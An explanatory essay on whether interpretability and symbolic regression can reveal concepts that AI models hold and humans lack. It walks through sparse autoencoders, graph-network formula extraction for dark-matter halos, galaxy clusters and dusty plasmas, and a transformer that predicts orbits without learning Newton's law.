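# Can interpretability find concepts that humans lack, and how would we recognize them?

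## What it would mean for a model to have a concept that people lack

Interpretability research studies what trained AI models have learned and how they compute their outputs. Researchers mostly look inside models for things people already know about, such as the grammar of a sentence or the safety of a king in chess. A smaller group studies models that now predict or play games better than any person, and hopes to learn something from them that nobody knew. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists this transfer of knowledge from machines to people among the field's longer-term uses.

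Superhuman performance on its own is weak evidence that a model has a concept people lack. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, plays chess better than any human, so it must be doing something that the best humans do not. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) separates three possibilities: the machine may simply compute more, it may reason in a new way with ideas that people already have, or it may hold knowledge that people do not have. Early chess engines are a fair example of the first. They used human chess knowledge and were strong because they checked vastly more variations than a player can, so there is little to learn from them except that more checking helps.

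A single surprising output is also weak evidence that a model has a concept people lack. In the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, and people have cited it ever since as a glimpse of machine knowledge. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that some general pattern on the board may have led to the move, and they add that nobody has yet understood the pattern. Until somebody does, the move could also have come from a very deep search through ordinary ideas.

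### Concepts, and the two sets

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that its holder can use it to solve some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who grasps what a beak is can use that concept to pick out birds. If one agent can pass a concept to another, and the second agent then does better at a task, this shows that the concept was useful and self-contained.

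A concept does not need a word. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that need not have any natural human description. The definition should still require a concept to be useful. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses a looser definition, which counts any property defined by some function of the machine, including "neuron 1383 fires". By that standard, every network has an enormous number of concepts that people lack, so finding one is no achievement.

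Schut and colleagues use a diagram of two overlapping sets that Been Kim, a coauthor, published in 2022. H contains what people represent, and M contains what the machine represents. King safety belongs in the overlap, since earlier researchers found traces of it inside chess engines. Some things lie only in H. This section is about M minus H, which contains machine-only concepts, those that the machine represents and people do not. Schut and colleagues think most interpretability research has tried to fit all of M into the overlap, with limited success.

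The picture is helpful but oversimplifies in at least two ways. First, H has no sharp boundary, because a world champion represents things about chess that a club player does not, and may never have put them into words. Second, a model's concept in the overlap often matches the human one only approximately. OpenAI found a single unit in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give such a unit a new label, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has checked.

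A deeper difficulty is ontology mismatch, in which the model groups things into different categories than people do. For example, whales belong with fish if animals are sorted by habitat, but with cows if they are sorted by descent. Switching from one system to the other changes the whole grouping rather than adding a single category. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes a related effect in networks, where a concept derived from a machine puts familiar human concepts into relations that contradict what people expect of them. Accommodating the new concept therefore requires people to rearrange their old ones.

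M minus H also includes both concepts people have not learned yet and concepts they could not learn even from good explanations. A concept of the first kind may soon stop being machine-only, if someone explains it. The term "alien concept" is best kept for the second kind.

### Four grades of novelty

A concept can be new to people in different degrees, from an unfamiliar link between known ideas to something nobody can put into words. Four grades of novelty are enough to sort the documented cases in physics, mathematics, chess, biology and the study of image and language models.

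- **New relation.** A link between quantities that people had already named. A café owner discovers that the number of wet umbrellas at nine o'clock predicts soup sales at noon.
- **New quantity.** A quantity nobody had defined, which can be written in existing terms. Weight divided by height squared was one, before anybody thought of the body mass index.
- **Teachable concept.** Something people can learn from examples before anyone can state it. After a few weeks a teacher can tell identical twins apart and still cannot explain how.
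- **Untranslated feature.** Something that researchers can locate and alter inside a model but that nobody can explain. An unlabelled knob on an old radio reliably changes the sound, and no one in the house can describe the change.

The grades measure how far people have got in putting something into words, not how much it matters. A new relation between two familiar quantities could win a Nobel Prize, while an untranslated feature could turn out to be worthless. An untranslated feature also may not be an alien concept, because failure to explain something so far is poor evidence that no explanation exists, particularly when only a handful of people have tried.

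### Equation discovery: searching for a formula

Researchers have two main ways to find out what a model has learned. One is equation discovery, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data or the behaviour of a trained model. Its main method is symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the best numbers for it. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form by trying combinations of variables and operations that the user supplies. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which imitates natural selection. The program generates random formulas, scores each against the data and discards the worst. It then makes replacements by changing part of one formula or swapping parts between two,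 and repeats the cycle until the fit is good enough or time runs out.

A pendulum shows how this goes. Suppose someone times pendulums 0.25, 1 and 4 metres long. On Earth, where gravity g is 9.81 metres per second squared, a full swing takes 1.02, 2.02 and 4.00 seconds by the stopwatch. On the Moon, where g is 1.62, the same pendulums take 2.46, 4.95 and 9.86 seconds. Given the length L, the gravity g and a few operations, a search might return these three candidates for the period T:

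| Formula | Length in symbols | Typical error in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| T = 3.47 × √L | 4 | 1.94 |
| T = 6.28 × √(L/g) | 6 | 0.013 |
| T = 6.28 × √(L/g) + 0.001 × g | 10 | 0.011 |

A formula's length is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, counting repeats. All three formulas are on the Pareto front, the list of formulas that are each more accurate than every shorter one. The six-symbol formula is the textbook law for small swings, with 6.28 as an approximation of 2π. The ten-symbol formula fits the readings slightly better because its extra term fits some of the stopwatch error, but it makes no physical sense, since it gives a pendulum of zero length a period of about a hundredth of a second.

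The Pareto front doesn't specify how to trade accuracy against length, so somebody has to choose. One common method is the default rule described in the *API Reference* for PySR, a widely used open-source program. The rule drops every formula whose error (here the mean squared error) exceeds 1.5 times the lowest on the list, which removes the formula that ignores gravity. From the remaining formulas, it selects the one with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per added symbol. That fall is about 5.0 per symbol when moving from four symbols to six, but only about 0.06 when moving from six to ten, so the rule selects the pendulum law.

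The choice can be much closer with messier data, and the threshold of 1.5 has no deep justification. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026), a cosmology study, takes two formulas from the same front. It uses the most accurate one for making predictions and the one at the "knee" of the curve, beyond which extra length adds little accuracy, for reporting and reading. This is sensible, but it means the researcher partly decides which formula counts as the one the search found.

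Desmond proposes a more principled measure, the minimum description length. This is the information needed to send someone the data using the formula, including the information needed to specify both the formula and its leftover errors. Specifying a formula with k symbols drawn from n distinct ones takes k × log n units. For the pendulum, the structure of the ten-symbol formula takes about nine more units than that of the six-symbol one, before counting its additional constant, while its closer fit saves less than one unit, so the six-symbol formula is better by this measure.

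A program that is good at choosing between formulas can still fail if its search never reaches the right one. Desmond ran five leading programs on 100,000 noiseless points from a bell curve, about as easy a test as the standard benchmarks offer. Four returned only approximations, and the fifth found the curve in a needlessly long form. Desmond's own method, which tries every possible formula up to a set length, recovered it exactly. Desmond has an interest in promoting that method, but the result is still evidence against treating a failed search as proof that no simple law exists. Exhaustive search is itself limited to formulas of around ten symbols, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with length.

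The larger limitation is that symbolic regression can only combine the variables people supply. It can use them to produce a new relation or a new quantity. If all the readings had come from Earth, no search could have found the role of gravity, because gravity would not have varied. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) uses this Earth-only version as a test problem, where the law reduces to T ≈ 2.0061 × √L. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, also warn that a search can return expressions that are mathematically correct but physically meaningless, so they want experts to pick the operations and judge the results.

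### Mechanistic interpretability: looking inside the network

In mechanistic interpretability, the other route, researchers examine and alter a trained network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. Suppose a network names the species of bird in a photograph, and we give it a picture of a puffin. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of, say, a thousand numbers and passes the list on. These internal numbers are called activations. The final layer gives every species a score, and "puffin" gets the highest.

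Those thousand numbers may contain information about the beak. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for patterns across many units. They call a pattern a feature when they treat it as a single element of what the network represents. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the thousand activations that is high when a beak is in view and low otherwise. Schut and colleagues assume that concepts take this form, and acknowledge that the assumption is strong. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

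A probe is the easiest way to look for the beak. The researcher collects photographs with and without visible beaks, records the network's activations for each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds on new photographs, the activations contain information about the beak, but the network may not use it. It could instead recognise puffins by their black and white plumage. A probe also needs labelled examples, and a person has to decide beforehand what to label, so probing is unlikely to find a concept that people have no name for.

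Sparse autoencoders remove the need for labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the list of activations, D is the dictionary and z records how strongly each feature is active. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity in z, so that most entries end up at zero, and λ sets how heavy that penalty is. For the bird network the dictionary might hold 8,000 features, of which a few dozen are active for any one photograph. Nobody has told the autoencoder what the features should be. To find out, the researcher pulls up the photographs that activate feature 4,017 most strongly and looks for what they share. Perhaps they all show hooked beaks. Perhaps they share nothing that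 anyone can see, and then the feature is either a candidate for the fourth grade of novelty or a by-product of the method. The second possibility is a live one. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features reappear.

Attribution measures how much something contributed to an output. It can score each pixel in the photograph or each feature in the network, and might attribute 4 of the 9 points in the puffin score to the beak feature. These scores are often estimates, and different methods can disagree sharply about the same prediction. An intervention is a more direct check. The researcher sets the beak feature to zero, lets the rest of the network run, and sees whether the puffin score falls by about 4 while unrelated outputs stay the same. Adding the feature to a photograph of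 a bird with its head tucked away should raise the score. If both predictions hold, the network is very probably using the feature, though it may be using other things too. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls a behaviour is not necessarily the only place where the network stores the concept.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, compare the characteristic weaknesses of the two routes. Interpretability, they write, is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*", so if a network has learned something false, even a flawless account of it describes a falsehood. Equation discovery can describe the world directly, but many different equations fit the same data. Choosing among them requires a preference for simplicity, and the search can't begin without variables at the right level.

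### What is in dispute, and what to ask of each case

The cases bear on a general disagreement about whether people can put a machine's concepts into human terms. Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently, and conclude that understanding AI will require new words. They set out opposing views, including that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, and that existing language is sufficient because a longer description can always replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, though only in a long and cumbersome way, so their disagreement with the last view is largely about convenience. The claim that some concepts are alien, and that no explanation would help, is much stronger and needs different evidence.

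One of the four questions that apply to every case is whether the structure is in the model at all, or whether the researcher's method put it there. Interventions help to answer this, but they do not settle what to call the structure. Barez and colleagues point out that labelling a feature a "borzoi detector" is a human choice, and that several descriptions may fit the same causal evidence.

The structure also may not be true of the world. Suppose the bird network has learned to associate puffins with grassy clifftops. That feature would pass every intervention test, but it would fail on puffins in a zoo, where the background is different.

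A result such as the pendulum law can be true and useful without being new, so researchers have to check a concept's novelty against what people already know, including specialists' unwritten knowledge. They can easily check too little, because the people best placed to study a network are rarely those who know the most about its subject, such as birds.

Finally, having a concept can mean being able to use it. *Because we have LLMs* proposes a practical measure, which is to show a person new examples and see whether they can predict how the machine would classify them. A person could pass that test without being able to explain the concept, as the teacher does with the twins. The reverse also happens, when researchers publish a formula that nobody ever uses.

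## Physics: formulas extracted from neural networks

Physics is a good field for testing methods of extracting formulas from neural networks, because physicists can simulate a world whose laws they chose, train a network on it, and check whether the method recovers those laws. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) ran this test. After training a network, they used symbolic regression to search for formulas that describe its internal parts. They then applied the same method to a problem in cosmology for which nobody had an exact formula.

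### The pipeline

Symbolic regression works poorly with many variables. Cranmer and colleagues gave the program Eureqa raw data on six bodies attracting one another and asked for a formula for the acceleration of one of them. The formula it returned fitted poorly and made no physical sense. A neural network can fit such data fairly easily, but training one does not produce a formula. The pipeline therefore uses a network to divide the problem into pieces small enough for symbolic regression.

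The network is a graph network, which treats the data as objects and the links between them. If the data describes eight particles in a box, a small neural network takes the masses, charges and positions of each pair and computes a list of numbers, called a message, from one particle to the other. The program adds up the messages arriving at each particle. A second small network takes that total and the particle's own properties and predicts its acceleration. This follows the structure of Newtonian mechanics, in which each neighbour exerts a force, the forces add up, and the total divided by the mass gives the acceleration. But training rewards only correct accelerations and doesn't specify what the messages should contain.

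The researchers then force the messages to be small, for a mathematical reason. Suppose one neighbour sends message a and another sends message b, and let F be the function by which the second network turns a summed message into a force. If the network predicts correctly for any number of neighbours, then

F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b)

because forces add. For any well-behaved function this means that F is linear, so it can only rotate, stretch or mix the components of the message. If the message also has as many components as the force (two in a flat world, three in ordinary space), F is normally reversible, and the message has to be the force itself, written along different axes. With a hundred components F is not reversible, because many different messages produce the same force.

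The simplest way to keep messages small is a bottleneck, which allows only two or three components but requires knowing the right number beforehand. Another is to allow a hundred components and penalise their absolute size, much as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder pushes most features to zero. A third method adds random noise to every component and penalises the network for making a component differ from pure noise.

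After training, the researchers record the most active message component for 5,000 pairs of particles, along with the masses, charges, displacements and distances, and use symbolic regression to search for a formula relating them. They choose a formula from the resulting list using much the same rule as PySR. They can extract a formula from the second network in the same way. Finally, they replace the networks with the formulas and refit the constants to the original data, because the errors from the two rounds of approximation would otherwise add up.

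If two functions each require a search through a billion formulas, searching for both together means considering a billion times a billion combinations. With a trained network in between, the two searches can be done separately, so the total is two billion formulas.

### Known force laws as a test

Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles under several force laws, including gravity, springs and electric charge, in two and three dimensions. They compared the messages with the true forces, then checked whether symbolic regression recovered each law. In the table, an R² of 1 means the strongest message components match the true force perfectly, up to a change of axes, and 0 means they don't match at all.

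| Limit on the messages | Match with the true force (R²) | Laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 components) | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 |
| Bottleneck (2 or 3 components) | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Penalty on size | 0.98 to 1.00, but 0.00 for charges | 6 |
| Added noise | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 |

One of the successes came from particles joined by springs in two dimensions. Tidied up slightly, the formula for the message was

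(0.60 Δx + 1.36 Δy) × (1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical displacements between two particles and r is the distance. The second bracket is zero at a distance of 1, which was the natural length of the springs, and it changes sign there, so the particles pull together when they are further apart and push away when they are closer. The first bracket gives the direction, along a slanted axis that the network happened to settle on. It is the correct law.

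A model's accuracy does not show whether its internals contain anything a physicist would recognise. The network with unlimited messages predicted accelerations about as well as the others. For one of the attractive forces in two dimensions, its error was 0.077, against 0.069 with the bottleneck and 0.079 with the penalty, yet its strongest message components were unrelated to the force. For charged particles in three dimensions, the penalised network predicted better than any other version, but symbolic regression could not extract the law from it. Cranmer and colleagues did recover the law for charges from the bottleneck network, and from a redesigned network whose messages were single numbers adding up to the system's energy. They make no general claim about when extraction will work.

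### A formula for dark matter

The new problem concerned dark matter, the invisible material that makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict a halo's overdensity, meaning how far the density at its centre exceeds the average, from its own properties and those of its neighbours. They took one simulated universe containing 215,854 halos and linked every pair less than about 150 million light years apart. They then trained a graph network with penalised messages, each with a hundred components. Only one component carried any information, while the other 99 varied by less than a hundred-millionth.

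Cosmologists' usual approach suggests a simple formula, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. The network yielded this instead:

overdensity = C₁ + E / (C₂ + C₃M)

E = the sum over all neighbours of (C₄ + m) / (C₅ + (C₆d)^C₇)

Here M is the halo's mass, m is a neighbour's mass, d is the distance between them, and the Cs are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-made formula and 0.421 for guessing the same value every time.

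That is a 27 per cent improvement, but the comparison somewhat favours the new formula, which has seven adjustable constants, while the hand-made one has three and a radius fixed in advance. The fitted exponent C₇ is 20.3, which is large enough that a neighbour's weight stays almost constant out to a certain distance and then drops sharply. At 80 per cent of that distance the neighbour still has 99 per cent of its full weight, and at 120 per cent it has about 2 per cent. So despite its unfamiliar form, E is again close to "the mass within a radius", with a softer edge and a fitted radius. This may be partly because the target, the overdensity, is itself a density smoothed over a region.

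The two formulas differ mainly in how they treat the halo's own mass. With the fitted constants, the hand-made formula gives a heavier halo in the same surroundings a higher overdensity, while the new one gives it a lower overdensity. Cranmer and colleagues say the new formula makes physical sense overall but some of its differences from the old one are "less clear", and they left a detailed interpretation for later.

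They also repeated the exercise without masses, which are harder to observe than motions. The new formula had nearly the same form, with the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass. This substitution is plausible because a heavy halo pulls things towards it faster. The new formula's error was 0.120, about the same as that of the hand-made formula that uses masses.

A test on unfamiliar data gives the best evidence that the formula captures more than a quirk of the network. The researchers held out the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the whole procedure, and got a formula of the same form. On the held-out halos, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. A short formula is less able to overfit the training data, and here that mattered more than the network's better fit.

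This relation is new, but it connects quantities that already had names (mass, distance, speed and overdensity), so it belongs in the first grade of novelty. Any part of a formula can be given a letter, so to reach the second grade a quantity should be useful outside the formula it came from, as the body mass index is. E is not a strong candidate because it is too similar to an existing quantity, the mass within a radius. The relation is also less certain to be correct than the errors suggest, because every halo came from the same simulation.

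### Weighing galaxy clusters

In *Augmenting astrophysical scaling relations with machine learning*, Wadekar, Thiele and colleagues (2022) worked on estimating the masses of galaxy clusters. The number of clusters of each mass depends on dark energy and on the mass of the neutrino, so more accurate cluster masses improve cosmological measurements. Astronomers can't measure these masses directly. One common way to estimate them uses the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Hot gas in a cluster adds a little energy to this radiation as it passes through, and the size of the effect, written Y, measures the total pressure of the gas. Simple theory predicts that the mass is proportional to Y^(3/5), but real and simulated clusters scatter around this relation.

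The simulation had only about 200 clusters of the relevant mass, too few to train a neural network well, so Wadekar and colleagues did not use one. They first used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to find which properties helped correct the standard estimate. They gave it each cluster's gas mass, stellar mass, two measures of concentration, shape, number of galaxies and the colour of its brightest galaxy. Shape, number of galaxies and colour did not help. They gave the remaining properties to PySR, along with addition, multiplication, division, powers and a few other operations.

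The formula they chose was

mass ∝ Y^(3/5) × (1 − A × c)

where c is the fraction of the gas that lies within half the cluster's radius, and A is a constant, about 0.4 in this simulation. Suppose two clusters have the same Y, but one has 30 per cent of its gas in the inner half and the other has 50 per cent. The brackets come to 0.88 and 0.80, so the first cluster is about 10 per cent heavier than the second, where the old formula would have made them equal. For large clusters the correction reduced the scatter by 20 to 30 per cent.

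Wadekar and colleagues could also explain why the formula works. The core of a cluster is messy because gas cools there and black holes reheat it, while the outskirts are much more alike from one cluster to the next. The formula subtracts a share for concentrated gas, which gives the core less weight. When the researchers left the cores out of the calculation, the scatter fell by a similar amount. This is a better check than a good fit because it tests the proposed explanation separately from the formula.

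PySR had found a more accurate formula, in which the ratio of star mass to gas mass appears as an exponent. The researchers rejected it because current surveys measure the mass of stars poorly, and because its other variable requires images too expensive to take for thousands of clusters. They were right to reject it, since astronomers cannot use a mass estimate they cannot calculate, however well it does in a simulation.

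The formula was also more accurate than the old one in CAMELS, a collection of more than 2,000 simulations that differ in their cosmology and in how black holes and exploding stars heat the gas. This was true even where the physics was very different. In one of the two families of simulations, however, the best value of A was 0.8 instead of 0.4, so the form of the correction seems to generalize better than its size. CAMELS also has few large clusters, which matter most here.

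These clusters are all simulated, with the gas mapped in three dimensions. Telescopes record a flat projection, and Wadekar and colleagues left projected data and the heaviest clusters to future studies. They also point out that simulations do not yet reproduce the cores of real clusters convincingly. They expect the correction to help even more if real cores are messier than simulated ones. That is reasonable, but the formula still depends on the part of the simulation that astronomers trust least.

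This relation is also new, though earlier researchers had already suggested that concentration affects the estimate, and one group had proposed a correction using a different measure of concentration. The contribution was a simple formula built from quantities that surveys can measure. The machine did the tedious work of trying combinations, and astronomers could understand the result at once.

### Dust in a plasma

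Unlike both of these, the dusty-plasma study from Emory University used real measurements. A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, and a dusty plasma also contains small solid particles, as Saturn's rings do. The particles become electrically charged and interact in ways that theory describes only approximately. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) set out to learn the forces directly from the particles' movements. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the work in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.

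The researchers suspended between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an argon plasma above a metal plate. A magnet in the plate kept the charged gas swirling, so that the spheres moved around instead of settling into a crystal. The spheres had to move because a force that changes with distance can only be measured if the distances change. Using a scanning sheet of laser light, the researchers recorded every sphere's position in three dimensions 200 times a second. The recording lasted 49 seconds in the experiment that the study describes most fully.

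Yu and colleagues built the model around Newton's second law. For horizontal movement it says

acceleration = pushes and pulls from the other particles + effect of the surroundings − drag × velocity

with each force divided by the particle's mass. Three small neural networks, trained together, supply the three terms. Each one gets only the inputs that its term should depend on. The interaction network, for instance, receives the horizontal distance between two particles but not their positions in the chamber, because moving both sideways together should make no difference. It does receive their heights, since the plasma changes with height. The researchers did not know the particles' masses, so they gave each particle an identifier, its average height. Heavier particles float lower.

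The model achieved an R² above 0.99 on held-out data in all five experiments. Yu and colleagues stress that this shows only that the three terms add up correctly. An error in one network could cancel an error in another.

The researchers checked this by estimating the particles' masses in two ways. The first used drag. A known law relates the drag on a sphere to its diameter and the gas pressure, so they could work out the diameter from the drag, then the mass from the diameter and the density of the plastic. The second used the interactions between particles. Two particles floating at the same height should push each other equally hard, so if one accelerates 2.6 times as much as the other, it is 2.6 times lighter. This method gives only relative masses, because the accelerations would be the same if every particle were four times heavier and carried twice the charge. The researchers set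 the scale using the largest spheres, whose size they knew from the manufacturer. The two estimates agreed closely, and because they came from different networks, they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

Some of what the model learned confirmed existing theory. Theorists had predicted that the forces between two particles would be unequal because charged gas streaming down past each particle leaves a wake beneath it. When the particles were close together and one was above the other, the force on one was about twice the force on the other. When the difference in height was larger, one particle was attracted to the other while repelling it.

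Two textbook assumptions did worse. In the standard theory of charging, the charge on particles at the same height is proportional to their diameter, and so to the cube root of their mass. A particle eight times heavier should therefore have twice the charge. Yu and colleagues fitted charge to a power of mass and found powers from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with the predicted 0.33. At 0.80, a particle eight times heavier has more than five times the charge. The power rose with gas pressure, although more collisions between ions and atoms should lower it, and the researchers say they cannot explain the discrepancy. The trend with pressure also rests on only five experiments at three pressures.

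The other assumption is about the screening length, the distance over which the repulsion between particles fades because the surrounding plasma weakens it. Physicists usually treat this length as a property of the plasma alone. To fit the learned forces, Yu and colleagues had to let it differ from pair to pair, by almost a factor of three, with larger values for larger particles. I would put less weight on this result than on the one about charge, because an earlier experiment had already reported the same dependence on size. The standard formula also has no term for the wakes, so it does not quite fit the learned forces, and the variation in screening length partly reflects that mismatch.

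The method itself could have produced these departures. To rule this out, the researchers ran the same analysis on simulated particles that obeyed the textbook rule for charge and had a constant screening length. It returned the correct masses and charges. When they included wakes, the inferred screening length was about 35 per cent too short, which supports the view that this number needs careful interpretation.

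The researchers left the forces inside the neural networks as curves, without extracting a new formula, and compared those curves with a formula that physicists had used for decades. They discovered that the curves differ from the formula in particular ways. This is again a new relation, between the charge, mass and pressure of real particles. It is the best supported of the three in this section because the evidence comes from an experiment and includes a check that could have failed.

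### What rediscovery is good for

When a program rediscovers a known result, we can check its answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, an early program that found forms of well-known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences in tables of numbers.

*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more powerful program. It trains a network whose rates of change are unusually accurate, uses them to split a problem into simpler parts, and then finds a formula for each part. On a standard set of 120 physics equations with noiseless data, it recovered every equation exactly. With noise equal to 10 per cent of the variation in the data, it recovered between 54 and 62, depending on how it chose among candidate formulas. This drop matters for discovery because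 real measurements always contain noise.

Ibata and colleagues also tried the program on real galaxies. Astronomers know that the acceleration of material circling in a disc galaxy follows closely from the acceleration that the visible matter alone would produce. To show this, astronomers normally add the contributions of gas and stars first. Ibata and colleagues kept the two separate to see whether the program would work out how to combine them. They chose this problem because the answer was already established.

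The program found that the gas contribution should be added to 0.56 ± 0.14 times the stellar disc's contribution. The multiplier converts starlight into mass, and astronomers expected about 0.5. A law based on this sum, fitted to 34 galaxies, predicted accelerations in 14 others to within a factor of about 1.35. A network that could use the two contributions in any way was off by a factor of about 4.5, so the sum captures what the galaxies have in common.

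Five candidate formulas connecting this sum to the observed acceleration did about equally well on the 14 galaxies, so the data don't determine which is correct. It's therefore possible to find the right quantity without finding the right law, and reporting only the top-ranked formula would have hidden this.

In another test, Ibata and colleagues replaced the observed accelerations with artificial ones that followed a known rule. One of their detection methods recovered the rule perfectly from clean data, but returned no rule when they added as much scatter as real galaxies show. A negative result from this method on real galaxies is therefore very weak evidence that no rule exists. Anyone claiming that a model contains no simple law should run a similar control.

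Rediscovery can mislead when researchers use their knowledge of the answer in the set-up. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, report that their program retraced the path from Kepler's laws to Newton's law of gravitation. The program needed values for the gravitational force, which telescopes can't measure, so the researchers calculated them from the orbits using Newton's second law. One of the formulas it then found gives the force in terms of mass, distance and orbital period, which is essentially the calculation that had produced the values. The other formula, Kepler's third law, was a real pattern in the data, so only that rediscovery counts for much as a test.

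### Can a formula contain anything new?

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still argue that the method can only rearrange human concepts, never add to them, because people choose what the formulas can be built from. Wadekar and colleagues, for example, supplied the concentration of gas as an input, and it appeared in the resulting formula. King says that researchers have worked since the 1970s on the underlying problem of how a machine could invent concepts its designers did not specify, and have not solved it. Xia and Zhang see much the same limit in their own program, which they think cannot reach deeper ideas such as the nature of an interaction.

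Adding more building blocks to the list would solve little. Bartlett and colleagues note that too few can exclude the right equation, while too many make the search impractical or encourage formulas that fit noise. They suggest that language models could propose variables after reading the scientific literature, but people would already have thought of most of them.

The pipeline of Cranmer and colleagues offers a better reply. In ordinary symbolic regression, people supply both the ingredients of the formula and the quantity to be explained, whereas in this pipeline they supply only the ingredients and the network produces the quantity. The training data did not include the force between two particles. The network learned a quantity that served as a force because it helped to predict accelerations, and symbolic regression then found a formula for it. In principle, a network could learn a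 quantity that no physicist had thought of in the same way.

I think this reply refutes the claim that nothing new can come out. A quantity written entirely in old terms can still be a new concept. For example, kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, and someone who knew only mass and speed would learn a great deal from being shown that combination. Xia and Zhang's program found a more modest example by itself, the reduced mass, mM/(M + m), which lets us treat two stars orbiting each other as a single body. This was a rediscovery, but it shows that symbolic regression can reach the second grade of novelty even without a neural network.

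This reply has limits. The designers of the graph network decided that particles would influence each other in pairs and that the influences would add up, which is already a large part of the concept of force. Influences that depend on three particles at once would not fit this design, and the mathematical argument that the messages must be forces would fail. The researchers also recognised the messages as forces by comparing them with the true forces. They could not do this with an unknown quantity, and the slanted axes would make it harder to spot.

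The pipeline also cannot express a quantity that its inputs do not determine. A particle's mass and position do not reveal its electric charge, so if charge had been missing from the inputs, no formula for the message could have included it. The dusty-plasma study comes closest to overcoming this limit. Yu and colleagues gave the model a tag for each particle instead of its mass, and the masses could be inferred from how particles with different tags behaved. A tag can stand in for a property that nobody has measured, or perhaps even thought of. But someone has to suspect that the particles differ in some hidden way, and in this case the tag was average height, which the researchers already knew to depend on mass.

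If a network learned something that the list of ingredients could not express, the first sign would probably be that the network was more accurate than its best formula. In the dark-matter test, the network's error on the training halos was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. Part of the difference is probably overfitting, since the network did badly on the dense halos it had not seen. The rest could be real structure that no formula built from the list can describe. Testing both on new halos like the training ones would separate these explanations, because overfitting would no longer help the network.

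## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without the law

Cranmer and colleagues built part of Newton's mechanics into their graph networks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a general-purpose network would arrive at the law of gravity without such help, just by learning to predict orbits. They had a historical precedent in mind. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

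F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also accounts for tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

### A good predictor with the wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol, so an orbit became a string of symbols. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved, and still about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

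To test whether the network had learned anything about forces, the researchers fine-tuned it, training it a little further to output the force on the planet at each point of its orbit. They first used our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The network predicted the force poorly at the other points.

They then fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They randomly sampled 1,000 of its force predictions for other systems and used PySR to search for a formula relating the force to the two masses and the distance. They did this five times, with a new sample each time.

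| Source | Force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

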